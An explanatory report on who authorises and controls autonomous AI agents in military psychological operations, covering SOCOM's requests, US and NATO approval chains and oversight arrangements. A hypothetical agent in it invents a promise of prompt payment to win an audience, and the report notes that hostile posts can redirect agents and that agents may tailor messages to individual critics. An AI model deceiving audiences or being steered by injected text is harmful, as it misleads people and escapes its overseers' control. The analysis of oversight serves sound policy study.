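# Command authority and rules of engagement for autonomous AI agents in military influence operations

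## What military influence operations are, and what an AI agent would do in them

Military influence operations are planned efforts by armed forces to change what foreign audiences believe and do. Armies have long used leaflets, loudspeakers and radio for this, and today they also run news sites, social media accounts and paid advertising. Officers and contractors have traditionally written the messages and decided who should receive them and when. Some armed forces now want artificial intelligence (AI) systems to do much of this on their own.

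US Special Operations Command (SOCOM), which oversees the special operations forces of all the American services, has asked for "agentic AI or multi-LLM agent systems with specialized roles" to support its influence work. An LLM is a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, and an agentic system pursues a goal over many steps with little human instruction. The request became public in August 2025, when The Intercept's *Pentagon Document* reported on a list of technology that SOCOM hoped to buy within five to seven years.

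The system would scrape online discussion, analyze it and answer posts with messages that fit the command's objectives. SOCOM wanted it to "suppress dissenting arguments" and to produce source material that others could cite in support of friendly arguments. It would also examine the profiles, networks and systems of people who try to discredit American messages, then use the findings to write messages aimed at that person or group. Planners would rehearse campaigns on simulations ranging from individual people to entire societies.

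SOCOM's staff gave speed as the reason, writing that the information environment moves too fast for military personnel to engage an online audience adequately and that a dedicated program could influence audiences "in real time". Dan Lessard, a SOCOM spokesperson, told The Intercept that the Pentagon develops and uses all such capabilities under its Responsible AI framework, which requires "human oversight and decision-making". He added that SOCOM's online influence work follows US law and policy and does not target the American public. The statement does not specify when a person would decide. Oversight could mean that a commander reads every reply before it goes out or, in a weaker sense, that the commander approves a campaign and reads a summary days later.

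### Psychological operations and their neighbors

The American military calls this work psychological operations, or PSYOP. Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War (the current title of the Secretary of Defense), restored that name on December 2, 2025 in the Department of War memorandum *Changing the Term Military Information Support Operations Back to Psychological Operations* (2025). Hegseth defined PSYOP as planned operations that convey "selected information and indicators" to foreign audiences. Their purpose is to influence emotions, motives and reasoning, and ultimately the behavior of foreign governments, organizations, groups and individuals, in favor of the department's objectives. An indicator is something an audience observes and interprets, such as a troop movement.

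From 2010 the department had called the same activity military information support operations, or MISO, partly to shed the bad associations of the older name. Hegseth argued that "PSYOP" fits the branding better, ends confusion and helps to "revive the warrior ethos". The memorandum set a deadline of September 30, 2026, the end of the fiscal year, and ordered a revision of the department's governing instruction from 2016. In older statutes, MISO means the same as PSYOP. The activity itself did not change. Richards's earlier SOCOM briefing slides, *Military Information Support Operations (MISO)*, had defined MISO in almost the same words.

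PSYOP belongs to a wider group of activities that soldiers have long called information operations. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) explains that American doctrine once grouped five activities under that term: PSYOP, military deception, electronic warfare, operations security (keeping one's own plans hidden) and computer network operations. Joint doctrine from 2022 replaced the term with "operations in the information environment", but the old one is still in daily use. SOCOM still invites industry to offer AI for an "Information Operations portfolio" that lists MISO and deception separately. According to Wasickanin's *The U.S. Army's Bold New Approach to Psychological Operations and Cognitive Warfare* (2026), the Army is merging its information operations officers into the PSYOP branch and has brought AI into the branch's qualification course.

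These boundaries matter for an AI agent because permission for one activity does not cover another. SOCOM's wish to reach the "profiles, networks, and systems" of its critics could lead a single program to cross several of these boundaries. Reading a critic's public profile is research for a message, but breaking into the critic's computer would be a cyber operation, which needs its own authority.

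Public affairs is a separate function, although its products can look much the same. Public affairs officers speak openly for the military and inform the press and the public, including Americans. PSYOP units address foreigners and try to change their behavior. Both now have reason to use the same software. In April 2026, Army Reserve public affairs soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, took a class on using the department's own generative AI platform to write news articles quickly. Their commander presented this partly as a way to counter enemy narratives (Rayno, 2026, *361st TPASE commander leads AI in Army public affairs operations class*). A PSYOP unit could use the same tool to produce a nearly identical article, but it would be working under different rules and for a different audience.

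Military deception aims to make an adversary's decision-makers act on a false picture. DefenseScoop's *Hegseth issues directive to bring back 'psyop' terminology* gives examples from recent Marine Corps doctrine: imitating a unit's electronic signature, setting up fake networks to hide the size of a force, and releasing odors that suggest a chemical weapon. Psychological operations (PSYOP) need not involve any falsehood. DiResta (2026), in *Fewer Bots, More Ads*, studied 553 recovered articles from Entorno Diario, a now defunct Pentagon-linked news site for Latin America. About 70 percent mentioned China, and none appeared to portray Chinese activity in the region favorably. Yet a check of 42 articles that the site's operators had promoted on X found only one major factual error. The slant came from the choice of stories and from headlines that claimed more than the facts supported. A rule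 that an AI agent must never state a falsehood would therefore still allow most of this technique.

PSYOP planners organize their work into target audiences, products, series and programs. A *target audience* is the group or individuals they choose to influence. A *product* is a single item for that audience, such as a leaflet, a video or a post. A *series* is a set of messages and actions aimed at one target audience for one supporting objective. Suppose a navy wants fishermen on a certain coast to report floating mines. A harbor poster, a radio spot and a short phone video would be three products in one series. Messages to the fishermen's families would form another series. Each series is part of a larger approved plan called a *program*, and commanders approve programs and products at different levels.

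An agent's work fits these units poorly. If it answers a thousand fishermen individually, it has made a thousand products in an afternoon. If it also tailors each answer to what it has learned about the recipient, as SOCOM wants it to do with critics, each target audience is a single person.

### How a language-model agent would work

A language model on its own produces text in reply to text. Developers train it to predict the next word across a very large body of writing, then train it further to follow instructions. They turn the model into an agent by running it in a loop with a goal, a record of its past steps, and tools such as a search engine, a database and a social media account. At each step, the model selects an action, and ordinary software carries it out and returns the result. The loop runs until the model signals that the task is complete or somebody stops it.

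In the case of the floating mines, the agent might first search local forums and find that the fishermen distrust the coast guard but follow a few boat mechanics who post repair videos. It drafts a message about the reward for reporting a mine and holds it until evening, when the boats are in. People reply that the reward takes months. The agent answers the complaint, sees its answer spread further than the original message, and builds the next day's posts around prompt payment. An officer chose the objective, but the agent chose the mechanics, the hour and the promise of prompt payment, which may not be true. In a multi-agent version, one model would collect material, another would write and a third would check drafts against the rules.

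Older social media bots repeat a script. In December 2025, SOCOM asked industry for tools that reason, adapt and make their own decisions, and it ruled out systems that follow predefined rules, according to DefenseScoop's *SOCOM seeks candidates for agentic AI experimentation* (2025). Its definition of agentic AI covers software that performs complex tasks "without human intervention or with limited human intervention". That wording is in tension with Lessard's assurance about human decision-making, though the request concerned special operations in general and Lessard was speaking of what the command actually develops and employs.

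Agents could also have less independence. In *Channeling Augustus*, a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Yayboke argues that agents would help most in choosing whom to message and when. Agents would find and rank the sources that matter in a foreign country, people would confirm the list, and other agents would then monitor those sources and suggest when and where to release a message. Yayboke also expects agents to write content, and wants people to hold "multiple points of control". Yayboke is also chief operating officer of FilterLabs.AI, so the advice is not disinterested.

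Experts The Intercept consulted disagreed about whether any of this is wise. William Marcellino, a behavioral scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, argued that Russia and China already run influence efforts at scale with AI and that countering them probably requires the same. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, argued that earlier campaigns worked badly and embarrassed the Pentagon when they were exposed, and said that "AI tends to make these campaigns stupider, not more effective." Brooking was particularly worried that planners who know little about a country will rely on a model that produces the answers they already want. USC Viterbi's *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (2026) describes a simulation in which ten influence agents coordinated a campaign among forty simulated ordinary users.

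### Three arrangements for human involvement

Under *approval of each message*, the agent may research, write and recommend messages, but a person must approve each one before release. If an agent drafts 2,000 replies a day and a reviewer spends one minute on each, reviewing a day's drafts takes more than 33 hours, or over four full working shifts. A unit under pressure will either send fewer messages or read them with so little care that approval becomes a formality.

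Under *supervision*, the agent releases messages on its own while a person watches and can stop it. This suits machinery whose faults are visible before they cause harm. But a message takes effect when somebody reads it, and deleting the post does not remove it from the reader's memory or from screenshots. The supervisor can therefore mostly prevent only further mistakes, after noticing one.

Under *approval of limits*, a person approves the boundaries and the agent acts freely within them. For the fishermen, the limits might specify the coast, the permitted themes, the accounts to use, a daily maximum of messages and an end date, and might forbid any promise about money. The person makes this decision before anyone knows what the audience will say, so its quality depends on how well the author of the limits foresaw the situations that arise. In the example, a ban on promises would have prevented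 the trouble over the reward.

SOCOM wants influence "in real time," which would be hard to achieve at the scale it has in mind if a person had to approve each message. Lessard's statement is compatible with all of these arrangements, since setting limits is also a human decision. A military could also combine them, for example by letting an agent answer routine questions freely while an officer approves any message addressed to a named critic.

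### Authority, rules of engagement and control

*Authority* is the right to order an operation. *Rules of engagement* are orders that state when, where and how forces may act, and which acts need a higher commander's permission. *Control* is the practical ability to change what a system is doing, or to stop it. In the mine campaign, a regional commander might have the authority to order the messages. The rules of engagement might allow messages to adults on that coast but require a general's permission before the agent answers a foreign official. A contractor's technician on the night shift might have control, through the ability to suspend the account, but no authority to order a campaign.

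A commander can thus have full authority over an agent but little control of it. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, told The Intercept that researchers have repeatedly shown how easily outsiders can divert an agent's behavior. An agent that reads hostile posts all day may encounter some that opponents wrote to redirect it. SOCOM recognized a related danger in weapons in its December 2025 request, noting that systems must not keep learning during use in some cases, such as "kinetic fires" (physical attacks), because learning may produce undesired behavior. DefenseScoop's account of the request mentions no similar restriction for messages.

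Outside investigators encounter the same separation. DiResta used Google's public advertising records to trace online ads for seven Pentagon-linked news sites to General Dynamics Information Technology, a defense contractor. The records identify who pays for the distribution but not who approves the articles, which DiResta treats as an open question.

### What SOCOM wants, what it has bought and what is in use

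The system in the August 2025 report is one that SOCOM has said it wants. In a separate technology announcement from mid-2025, covered in DefenseScoop's *SOCOM adds new advanced AI capabilities to tech wish list*, the command also sought agentic AI for unmanned vehicles. *Artificial Intelligence and Military Information Support Operations in Strategic Competition*, a paper that the military's Joint Special Operations University published in November 2025, urges special operations forces to write AI into their influence doctrine, including real-time analysis of public sentiment.

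SOCOM planned a trial of agentic AI at a Florida bombing range. MeriTalk, a trade publication, reported the dates as April 13–17, 2026. The uses SOCOM listed included software development, intelligence analysis, mission planning and "mission execution". It did not list influence operations, but "mission execution" is broad enough to include them.

Publicly known contracts cover tasks close to those of an influence agent. In October 2026, SOCOM signed a prototype agreement worth up to $7.5 million with Smack Technologies, a Texas startup, for software that generates and repairs campaign plans (Vincent, 2026, *Smack Technologies lands new deal for AI prototype*). Language models play only a narrow part in the software, but its design resembles approval of limits because each local copy works within bounds set by higher headquarters and carries on alone when communications fail. Aptima, another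 contractor, announced an early-stage SOCOM award for AI that tracks how narratives develop online and how target audiences respond to them. That AI would handle an influence agent's monitoring but not its writing or posting. Press coverage up to early December 2026 appears to contain no SOCOM award for a complete influence agent, although a classified contract would not show up there.

Influence operations already use generative AI to make content. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) reports that Iranian state propagandists have used Anthropic's Claude to draft doctrine for their campaigns, and that a former editor-in-chief of the Russian outlet Sputnik Moldova used it to produce articles. On the American side, one of the sites in an earlier study by DiResta put an AI-generated newscaster on Instagram. The network that site belonged to drew more than 67 million views on X.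 It apparently reached people mainly through paid promotion, and DiResta found no sign that a large bot network was behind the views.

The closest reported American case is La Tilde, a Spanish and English news site that mixes personal finance tips with praise for US military operations. For *The Pentagon Is Running an AI Propaganda Mill Targeting Latin America*, Biddle (2026) ran the site's articles through an AI-text detector and got several positive results. Such detectors make mistakes, but the site also carries no bylines, and its promotional video shows a newspaper with a garbled headline typical of AI images. One unnamed defense official told Biddle that the site serves Special Operations Command South, SOCOM's arm for Latin America. A spokesperson for that command responded with the site's notice of US government funding and declined to say more, while US Southern Command, the regional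 headquarters, denied any connection. If the official is right, an American special operations command is publishing machine-written articles for foreign readers. Biddle's evidence does not show that software also chose the readers or the timing.

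## How a US psychological operation is approved, from program to single message

In the US system, civilian officials in Washington approve the plan for a psychological operation, and military commanders nearer the audience usually approve the messages. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-13.2* sets out the whole chain. It dates from 2014, so it uses the older name, military information support operations, and the older title, Secretary of Defense. The work has seven phases:

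1. Planning: a commander's staff writes a program and submits it for approval.
2. Target audience analysis: specialists study the foreign groups listed in the program, to learn how open each is to influence and whether it could bring about the result the commander wants.
3. Series development: the unit plans each series, including its mix of media and how to carry it out.
4. Product development and design: writers and artists draft the individual items and test them.
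5. Approval: commanders review the series and sign it.
6. Production, distribution and dissemination: the unit prints, records or uploads the products and gets them to the audience.
7. Assessment: analysts compare what the audience did with what the commander wanted.

Approval in the fifth phase covers only the series. The program needs its own approval during the first phase, and Washington must also issue an execute order before the operation can start. A single leaflet therefore needs three permissions, and the people who grant the first two may never see it.

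### From a commander's proposal to an approved program

A program starts with a combatant commander, the four-star officer in charge of one of the military's regional or functional commands. The commander's planners normally include it in a larger plan, either the theater campaign plan, which covers the command's continuing peacetime activities in its region, or an operation plan for a possible war. A commander who needs to begin before the larger plan is approved can submit the program separately.

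The proposal goes first to the Joint Staff, which works for the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and then to the Secretary's office. There the assistant secretary for special operations and low-intensity conflict reviews it and circulates it to other departments and agencies, which may recommend changes. The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell planners to coordinate with the State Department, the Central Intelligence Agency and the Drug Enforcement Administration, among others.

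A civilian in Washington approves each program. The Secretary of Defense approves programs that are part of a campaign or operation plan. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Pentagon's senior civilian for strategy and relations with other countries, approves those that stand alone. The publication is not entirely consistent about who approves peacetime programs. Under one passage, the Secretary approves every program in a theater campaign plan, but another requires the under secretary's approval for peacetime programs, many of which belong to such plans.

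Some programs are approved in advance for missions that arise at short notice, such as evacuating civilians, intercepting ships and delivering disaster relief. A separate instruction from the Chairman, numbered 3110.05, contains these programs and their standing objectives. A commander who suddenly has to evacuate an embassy can use one of them instead of waiting for a new program to go through every office.

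### The execute order

An approved program still needs an execute order before it can begin. In the words of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Authority of a program does not equal permission to execute." The Chairman issues the order with the Secretary's approval. It may cover psychological operations alone or a larger operation that includes them.

The separation makes sense because planners prepare for wars that may never happen. The Secretary can approve a program urging a potential enemy's soldiers to surrender, and the program can remain in an operation plan for years while nobody is allowed to drop leaflets on that country.

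The execute order also gives the combatant commander the approved program, permission to carry it out and authority to approve message series, along with any conditions. A deployment order then transfers the units and states their mission, funding and rules of engagement.

### What a program must contain

The Joint Chiefs of Staff list encouraging surrender, desertion and malingering among the wartime tasks of psychological operations. Suppose US forces are at war with Country X, whose army has placed thousands of poorly trained conscripts along a river. The combatant commander proposes a program to persuade them to surrender. The left column below follows the main headings of the official format, and the right column is invented.

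| Part of the program | The surrender program |
|---|---|
| Objective | Reduce armed resistance along the river |
| Authorized audiences | Conscripts at the front; their families; the sergeants and junior officers who lead them |
| Restricted audience | People in the neutral country downstream |
| Themes to stress | Humane treatment, food, medical care |
| Themes to avoid | Religion, ethnic grievances, offers of money or asylum |
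| Attribution (whether and when the sender is named) | The United States, at once |
| Means of delivery | Leaflets, radio, loudspeakers, text messages |
| Who approves messages | The commander of the joint task force fighting the war |
| Assessment | Weekly counts of surrenders and interviews with prisoners |
| Funding | The task force's operating budget |

The planners must also estimate the risk to the US government and the chance that the messages will reach people outside the chosen audiences. They state when the program takes effect, which rules of engagement apply and what public affairs officers should tell the press.

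The objective is broad, so the planners break it into observable supporting objectives. These follow a fixed pattern of audience, verb and object, as in the official example "TA reports insurgent activity to local authorities", where TA stands for target audience. The plan has 60 products, in four series for three audiences. Two series are for the conscripts, because the task force wants two things from them. One has 24 products on how to cross the river and surrender, and the other has 12 urging them to leave their heavy weapons unmanned. The third series has 14 products asking families to pass the surrender instructions on to their sons, and the fourth has 10 urging sergeants and junior officers to let the men go.

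### One leaflet, from draft to delivery

One of the 24 products about crossing the river is a leaflet with a map of a bridge, a drawing of a soldier approaching with his rifle slung muzzle down, and a promise of food and medical care.

The work begins with audience analysis. The PSYOP unit learns from intelligence reports that many conscripts want to leave but believe that the Americans shoot prisoners. A writer, an illustrator and a translator then draft the leaflet to address that fear. They show it to refugees from the conscripts' home district, and two of the refugees think the drawing shows a man walking to his execution. The illustrator adds a medic and a table with food. By the time commanders receive the series for approval, the leaflet has been tested on a few members of the public.

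The commander of the PSYOP unit signs first, judging whether the series is likely to work and whether its messages are consistent with one another. The leaflet and the other 23 products in its series go up for approval as one package, so the task force commander receives four packages for the whole program instead of 60 separate requests.

Next the package goes around the task force's staff. The Joint Chiefs of Staff do not fix the list of offices, so the four reviewers here are a plausible example. The intelligence officer confirms that conscripts are within reach of the bridge. The lawyer checks the promise of good treatment against the law of war and the artwork against US copyright law, which applies to these products. The operations officer checks that nobody plans to bomb the bridge. The public affairs officer compares the leaflet with what the task force has told journalists. At each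 headquarters an action officer tracks the package and chases late replies.

The task force commander, a three-star general, signs last. The unit may not start printing until then, because the rules require approval before production, not just before release. The Secretary of Defense approved the program and the execute order without seeing this leaflet.

The printed leaflets then go to whoever can deliver them, in this case the Air Force, whose own commander keeps control of the aircraft and decides when they fly. One approval covers every copy of a leaflet. According to Robert Andrews, then a senior Pentagon official for special operations, American aircraft dropped more than 10 million leaflets on Afghanistan in about a week in October 2001, and policymakers in Washington had approved the themes. The reviewers' workload depends on how many different leaflets there are, so tailored messages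 from an AI agent would multiply it.

In the last phase, analysts count what the unit did, such as how many leaflets it dropped (measures of performance), and what the audience did, such as how many conscripts crossed the bridge (measures of effectiveness). If surrenders rise after the drop, the leaflet may be part of the cause, but so may hunger or a week of shelling. Interviewing prisoners helps because they can explain why they crossed.

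Official accounts of past operations show how hard this is. In Afghanistan, local police reported that six Taliban had surrendered, and that 25 more were expected to, after hearing radio messages of unknown origin that told them to stop fighting. The Joint Chiefs of Staff take this as a sign that an American broadcast worked, although the fighters may have had other reasons to surrender. Their evidence from Peru is better. An American team there helped advertise rewards for information about terrorist crimes, and several informants who collected rewards said print and radio messages had prompted them to call the police.

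### Which powers move down and which stay in Washington

Suppose the enemy blows up the bridge. The PSYOP unit can redraw the map around another crossing and take the revised leaflet back to the task force commander. But if the task force wants to give the leaflet to village militiamen too, who are not on the program's list of audiences, the request has to go back to the Secretary, because only the original approver can change a program's objectives or audiences.

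| Decision | Who holds it | Can it move down? |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a program within a campaign or operation plan | Secretary of Defense | It stays in Washington |
| Approving a stand-alone program | Under Secretary for Policy | It stays in Washington |
| Changing a program's objectives or audiences | Whoever approved the program | No |
| Permitting execution | The President and the Secretary, through the Chairman's order | No |
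| Approving series in a war or crisis | Secretary of Defense | Yes, to the combatant commander and then to lower commanders, as the execute order allows |
| Approving products in peacetime | Under Secretary for Policy | Yes, to what the Joint Chiefs call the "appropriate level" |
| Approving series that US troops develop for a multinational force under a foreign commander | Combatant commander | Yes, to the senior US officer, or to the foreign commander if the Secretary agrees |

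The Joint Chiefs of Staff want commanders to pass approval authority down to the lowest practical level that the Secretary permits. The approver can be the commander of a maneuver unit, meaning troops who move and fight on the ground. The Secretary can also attach conditions, such as allowing only certain media or reserving approval of sensitive content for a higher headquarters. In the surrender program, the task force commander might approve ordinary leaflets but have to send any message that names an enemy general to the combatant commander.

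The American PSYOP task force in Afghanistan took its products for approval to the deputy chief of staff of US Forces-Afghanistan, who was far below Washington but still at the top headquarters in the country.

### The ambassador's say in peacetime

In a country where the United States is at peace, the US ambassador supervises American agencies and may restrict psychological operations. The plan or program states whether the ambassador must agree before a team acts. The team stays under military command even when it works from the embassy, so the ambassador can narrow or block its work but does not command it.

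The 2014 publication describes several such teams, and their output could be small. In June and July 2012, four soldiers and a civilian analyst went to Guatemala to support an operation against drug smuggling. With help from three Marines, they planned and developed five radio messages, few enough that an embassy official could have read all the scripts in one short sitting.

The surrender program has no such check inside Country X, where the American embassy would have closed when the war began. But people in the neutral country downstream can pick up the same radio broadcasts, and the US ambassador there may have views on their content.

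### The dispute over speed

The Joint Chiefs of Staff were already worried about delays in 2014. They called for an "uncomplicated, rapid product approval process" and warned commanders not to burden it with unnecessary staff work.

Twelve years later, Colonel John Wilcox, an Army civil affairs officer, argues in Small Wars Journal's *What Strategy Demands from Influence Practitioners* (2026) that approval is still much too slow. The article opens with an operator who has waited more than 72 hours for permission to publish a truthful exposé of foreign influence, while a fake video of an allied commander committing a war crime has drawn three million views. The request is stuck in a legal review that the military designed for air strikes and other physical attacks. Wilcox gives no date, place or unit, so the scene is an illustration rather than a documented case. Elsewhere the article variously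 puts the American decision cycle at days, weeks, and "weeks or months", but it provides no records of how long any real request took.

Wilcox wants senior officials to set limits and let practitioners act freely within them, instead of requiring permission for every action. The American system already works this way between Washington and the field, because the Secretary approves a program and leaves individual leaflets to others. Wilcox would extend it to the people who write and publish the messages. Wilcox also asks commanders to treat the risk of doing nothing as greater than the risk of an imperfect message.

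Some of the delay may come from staff habits rather than from who has to sign. Wilcox complains of "phantom doctrine", in which staff officers mistake doctrine for binding policy and insist on steps that no policy requires. The 2014 publication partly supports this complaint, since its preface allows commanders to depart from it in exceptional circumstances, though they must still follow the limits in an execute order.

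The argument for keeping approval at a high level is that a local commander cannot see everything other units are planning or promising. Suppose a brigade's colonel could approve the river leaflet alone. The leaflet might send conscripts to a crossing that the neighboring brigade plans to shell that night, when only the task force headquarters knows both plans. Or one brigade might promise the conscripts that they will go home after the war, while another promises them a new life in America, which no colonel has the authority to offer. Conscripts who compare the two leaflets will not believe either one.

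Wilcox's suggestions for avoiding delay would make some senior officials more cautious. Wilcox advises practitioners to look for someone who already has the necessary permission instead of requesting their own. Wilcox also recommends a network of outside helpers, including "pirates", meaning local groups that can do "the necessary unpleasant work that uniformed forces cannot". A general might reasonably ask who would be responsible for what those groups publish.

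Letting a colonel approve packages will speed up the process if they are waiting for a busy four-star commander to sign them. If they are waiting for a lawyer or an intelligence check, the colonel will wait just as long unless the brigade gets its own lawyer and analysts. If the program leaves out an audience, only officials in Washington can add it.

### The House proposal on colonel-level approval

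In June 2026, Representative Joe Wilson of South Carolina proposed an amendment to the House's fiscal 2027 defense bill that would have the Pentagon study the question. The study would look at commanders below the combatant commander, including those at grade O-6 (a colonel or Navy captain). It would cover all "tactical information operations", a wider field than psychological operations.

Wilson's amendment, which the House Armed Services Committee published with others to the bill, attributes delays to the requirement that top commanders approve messages. Combatant commanders are responsible for an entire region or function, so a timely message can become outdated or harmful before they review it. The amendment notes that in other kinds of operation, colonels and more junior officers routinely order tactical actions within a framework their superiors have approved. But it also acknowledges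 that information operations carry particular risks for foreign policy, legal compliance and escalation, which may justify keeping substantial oversight with senior commanders.

The Secretary would have 180 days after the bill became law to report to Congress. The report would have to assess existing bottlenecks and their effect on speed, and so would supply some of the evidence missing from Wilcox's article. For each option, the Pentagon would set out the benefits and dangers, the training lower commanders would need, and how their superiors could still see what they were doing. The report would also compare how the military delegates authority over artillery and air support, electronic warfare, and cyber operations. It would look at allies that have already let lower commanders approve information operations.

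The study would also have to consider remedies that leave formal authority where it is. Combatant commanders could get more staff for this work or approve certain categories of message in advance. In the surrender program, they might pre-approve every leaflet that changes only the map, so that a general doesn't have to sign off each time a crossing moves.

Wilson's amendment starts from the premise that approval is concentrated with four-star commanders under Directive 3600.01, the Pentagon's general policy on information operations. That doesn't fully match the Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2014 doctrine for psychological operations, which already allows the commander of a maneuver unit, such as a colonel leading a brigade, to approve series if the Secretary permits it. So part of the question is whether colonels should hold this power by default or only when a particular order grants it.

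The committee placed the amendment in a package with 25 others. It approved the defense bill on June 4 (Roll Call, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*, 2026), and the full House passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). It is unclear whether the study was still in the text that passed. The Senate has its own defense authorization bill, S. 4784 (cited in Senate Appropriations Committee, *Defense, 2027*), and the study could become law only if both chambers accept a text that includes it. Even then, it would require the Pentagon to write a report and would not give any colonel new authority.

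### What has changed since 2014

The rules around the 2014 publication have changed unevenly. Wilson's amendment describes Directive 3600.01 as current policy in June 2026, although joint doctrine no longer uses the term in the directive's title, "Information Operations". Hegseth's renaming memorandum ordered a revision of the Pentagon's 2016 instruction on psychological operations. Another amendment in Wilson's package, from Representative Trent Kelly of Mississippi, would introduce another name, replacing "military information support operations" with "psychological and cognitive warfare" in the statute that lists special operations activities.

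The 2014 publication's current formal status is uncertain, but staff officers evidently still rely on doctrine of about that age. Wilcox complains in Small Wars Journal that they take requirements from a pamphlet more than ten years old, but does not name the pamphlet.

Other parts of the system are secret. The publication cites Directive S-3321.1 for the approval of overt operations in peacetime, and the "S" means the Pentagon has classified the directive as Secret. Commands also protect their plans and messages before an operation begins. Outsiders can therefore learn how approval is supposed to work, but usually not how far the Secretary has delegated it in a given region or which audiences a live program lists.

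The office that reviews programs for the Secretary is also changing. On November 2, 2026, Hegseth gave the assistant secretary for special operations and low-intensity conflict a second title, Assistant Secretary of War for the Office of Strategic Services, after the American spying and sabotage agency of the Second World War. Roza (2026), in *The Pentagon brings back World War II-era OSS for special operations missions*, reports that Hegseth also plans to add 75 civilians, 25 service members and $45 million. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had found that the office lacked the staff and resources to oversee special operations properly. More reviewers could speed up program approval or make the review more thorough, but they would not affect the queue at a task force headquarters, where most messages are approved.

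Hegseth also wants to promote the head of the office from assistant secretary to under secretary. In the 2014 chain, the assistant secretary advises the Under Secretary for Policy, who approves stand-alone programs. If the two officials held the same rank, the Pentagon would have to decide which of them gives that approval. The promotion needs Congress's consent, as Roza notes, and Democrats will control Congress from 2027.

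## How other militaries and NATO assign this authority

NATO divides this authority much as the United States does, with politicians approving the plan and commanders approving the messages. But the North Atlantic Council, NATO's highest political body, decides by consensus among all 32 member governments, so any one of them can keep an audience off the approved list.

Under NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Psychological Operations* (2014), an operational headquarters proposes the effects it wants, the audiences, the themes to avoid and any other limits. The Supreme Allied Commander Europe's staff reviews the proposal and adds it to the plan for the whole operation, which goes to the Council for approval. The operational headquarters then develops the themes and messages itself, so it may choose any theme that serves the approved effects and that the Council-approved plan does not forbid.

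Commanders approve the products, and NATO tells them to delegate approval to the lowest appropriate level so that teams can act on brief opportunities. Rules of engagement and an annex to the plan give guidance on methods and media. If the war over the river crossing were a NATO operation, ambassadors in Brussels would approve the conscripts as an audience and the ban on offering asylum. A general in the field, or someone more junior, would approve the leaflet.

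Militaries already let people deliver some messages without individual approval, within approved limits. Small PSYOP teams may adapt their scripts to a village if they follow guidelines from higher headquarters. Ordinary soldiers also talk to residents, often without planning to, and NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Information Operations* (2023) recommends training them and giving them a simple narrative to build on.

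The 2023 doctrine is stricter about contacts at the strategic level, such as those meant to influence another government's diplomacy. NATO's political headquarters or its top military headquarters, SHAPE, normally directs or approves them, and nobody may delegate them below a joint force command. An AI agent that answers everyone who replies to it would therefore need a way to recognize strategic-level contacts, such as an exchange with a foreign minister.

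### National caveats

NATO has no standing PSYOP forces and borrows units from its members. A government normally transfers authority over its unit to the NATO commander, but NATO acknowledges that some governments consider these units too politically sensitive to transfer. A government can attach restrictions, called national caveats, or keep the unit under its own command and help only when it agrees with the effects and themes. It could presumably use a caveat to forbid its unit from releasing machine-written messages, even if the commander's other units were doing so.

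Allies also keep national control of offensive cyber operations and volunteer them case by case, so a NATO commander who wanted an agent to break into a critic's account would need a willing government as well as approval through the targeting process. The United States has also recorded a reservation to the 2023 doctrine, directing American personnel to follow US doctrine where the two differ, so an American agent on a NATO operation would be subject to American rules.

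### What NATO has changed since 2014

NATO's list of approved audiences used to be part of an operation plan. Under *AJP-10*, its 2023 doctrine on strategic communications, the Council approves audiences "through a range of means", including communications strategies and campaign guidance, because NATO now sees itself as constantly competing with rivals. Military headquarters issue some of these documents. If no higher framework covers an activity, a lower headquarters can write its own, defining audiences and themes, but it must coordinate with SHAPE. A commander might have to check several documents to find out whether an agent may address a certain group.

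NATO may go further. In June 2025 it submitted a new concept of cognitive warfare to its Military Committee for approval, according to Bansept (2026) in *Convaincre pour vaincre*, a study for the French research institute Ifri. Bansept does not report whether the committee approved it. The concept would allow NATO to act on adversaries' perceptions before hostilities begin. Its long-term goals include "cognitive microtargeting", or tailoring messages to very small groups or individuals, and digital twins that simulate how audiences react. SOCOM asked industry for similar capabilities.

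It is unclear how much of the 2014 doctrine still applies. The British government, which had adopted it as national doctrine, has withdrawn it, and the official page for *Allied Joint Doctrine for Psychological Operations (AJP-3.10.1)* (2015) describes it as no longer current. No successor appears to be public, and NATO's 2023 doctrine still refers readers to the 2014 doctrine for details. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025) lists a separate policy on rules of engagement, MC 0362/2, among its references.

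None of these doctrines contains a specific rule on AI in influence work. The 2023 text on information operations mentions emerging technologies only as a source of opportunities and risks. In 2021, NATO adopted six general principles for the responsible use of AI, including accountability and the ability to switch a system off, but they do not specify who must approve a message.

### Britain

Britain uses NATO doctrine with its own additions, which take precedence where the two conflict. The Chief of the Defence Staff, the country's most senior officer, issues a directive for every operation. According to the British additions to NATO's 2023 doctrine, the directive identifies the main audiences and the effects that British forces should have on them. The government sets the policy behind the directive, but a military officer signs it, whereas a US commander would propose the audiences to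 the Secretary of Defense.

The British additions to the 2014 doctrine also grade the research behind a message. The highest grade requires scientifically tested fieldwork in the country and in its language, such as a six-month project. A soldier asking a baker what might influence the neighbors gets the middle grade, and internet research gets the lowest. An agent that learned about its audience only from online material might therefore get only the lowest grade, regardless of how much it read.

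### Canada's 2020 inquiries

In April 2020, Canadian Joint Operations Command, which runs most of the country's military operations, prepared an influence campaign aimed at Canadians. The armed forces were helping with the COVID-19 pandemic, and the command wanted to discourage civil disobedience and reinforce the government's health messages. The cabinet had not requested or authorized the campaign. General Jonathan Vance, then chief of the defence staff, stopped it after advisers questioned its legality and ethics.

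In a December 2020 report, retired Major-General Daniel Gosselin found that officers at the command believed they could develop and carry out the plan without approval from above. Yet the armed forces had already acknowledged that their information operations policies were aimed at adversaries and had limited application at home. David Pugliese of the *Ottawa Citizen* obtained the report and described its findings in September 2021.

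That autumn, reservists training in Nova Scotia forged a letter from the provincial government warning residents about wolves. The letter spread beyond the exercise and alarmed people who believed it. A military investigation found that the soldiers lacked formal training and did not properly understand the rules on propaganda techniques.

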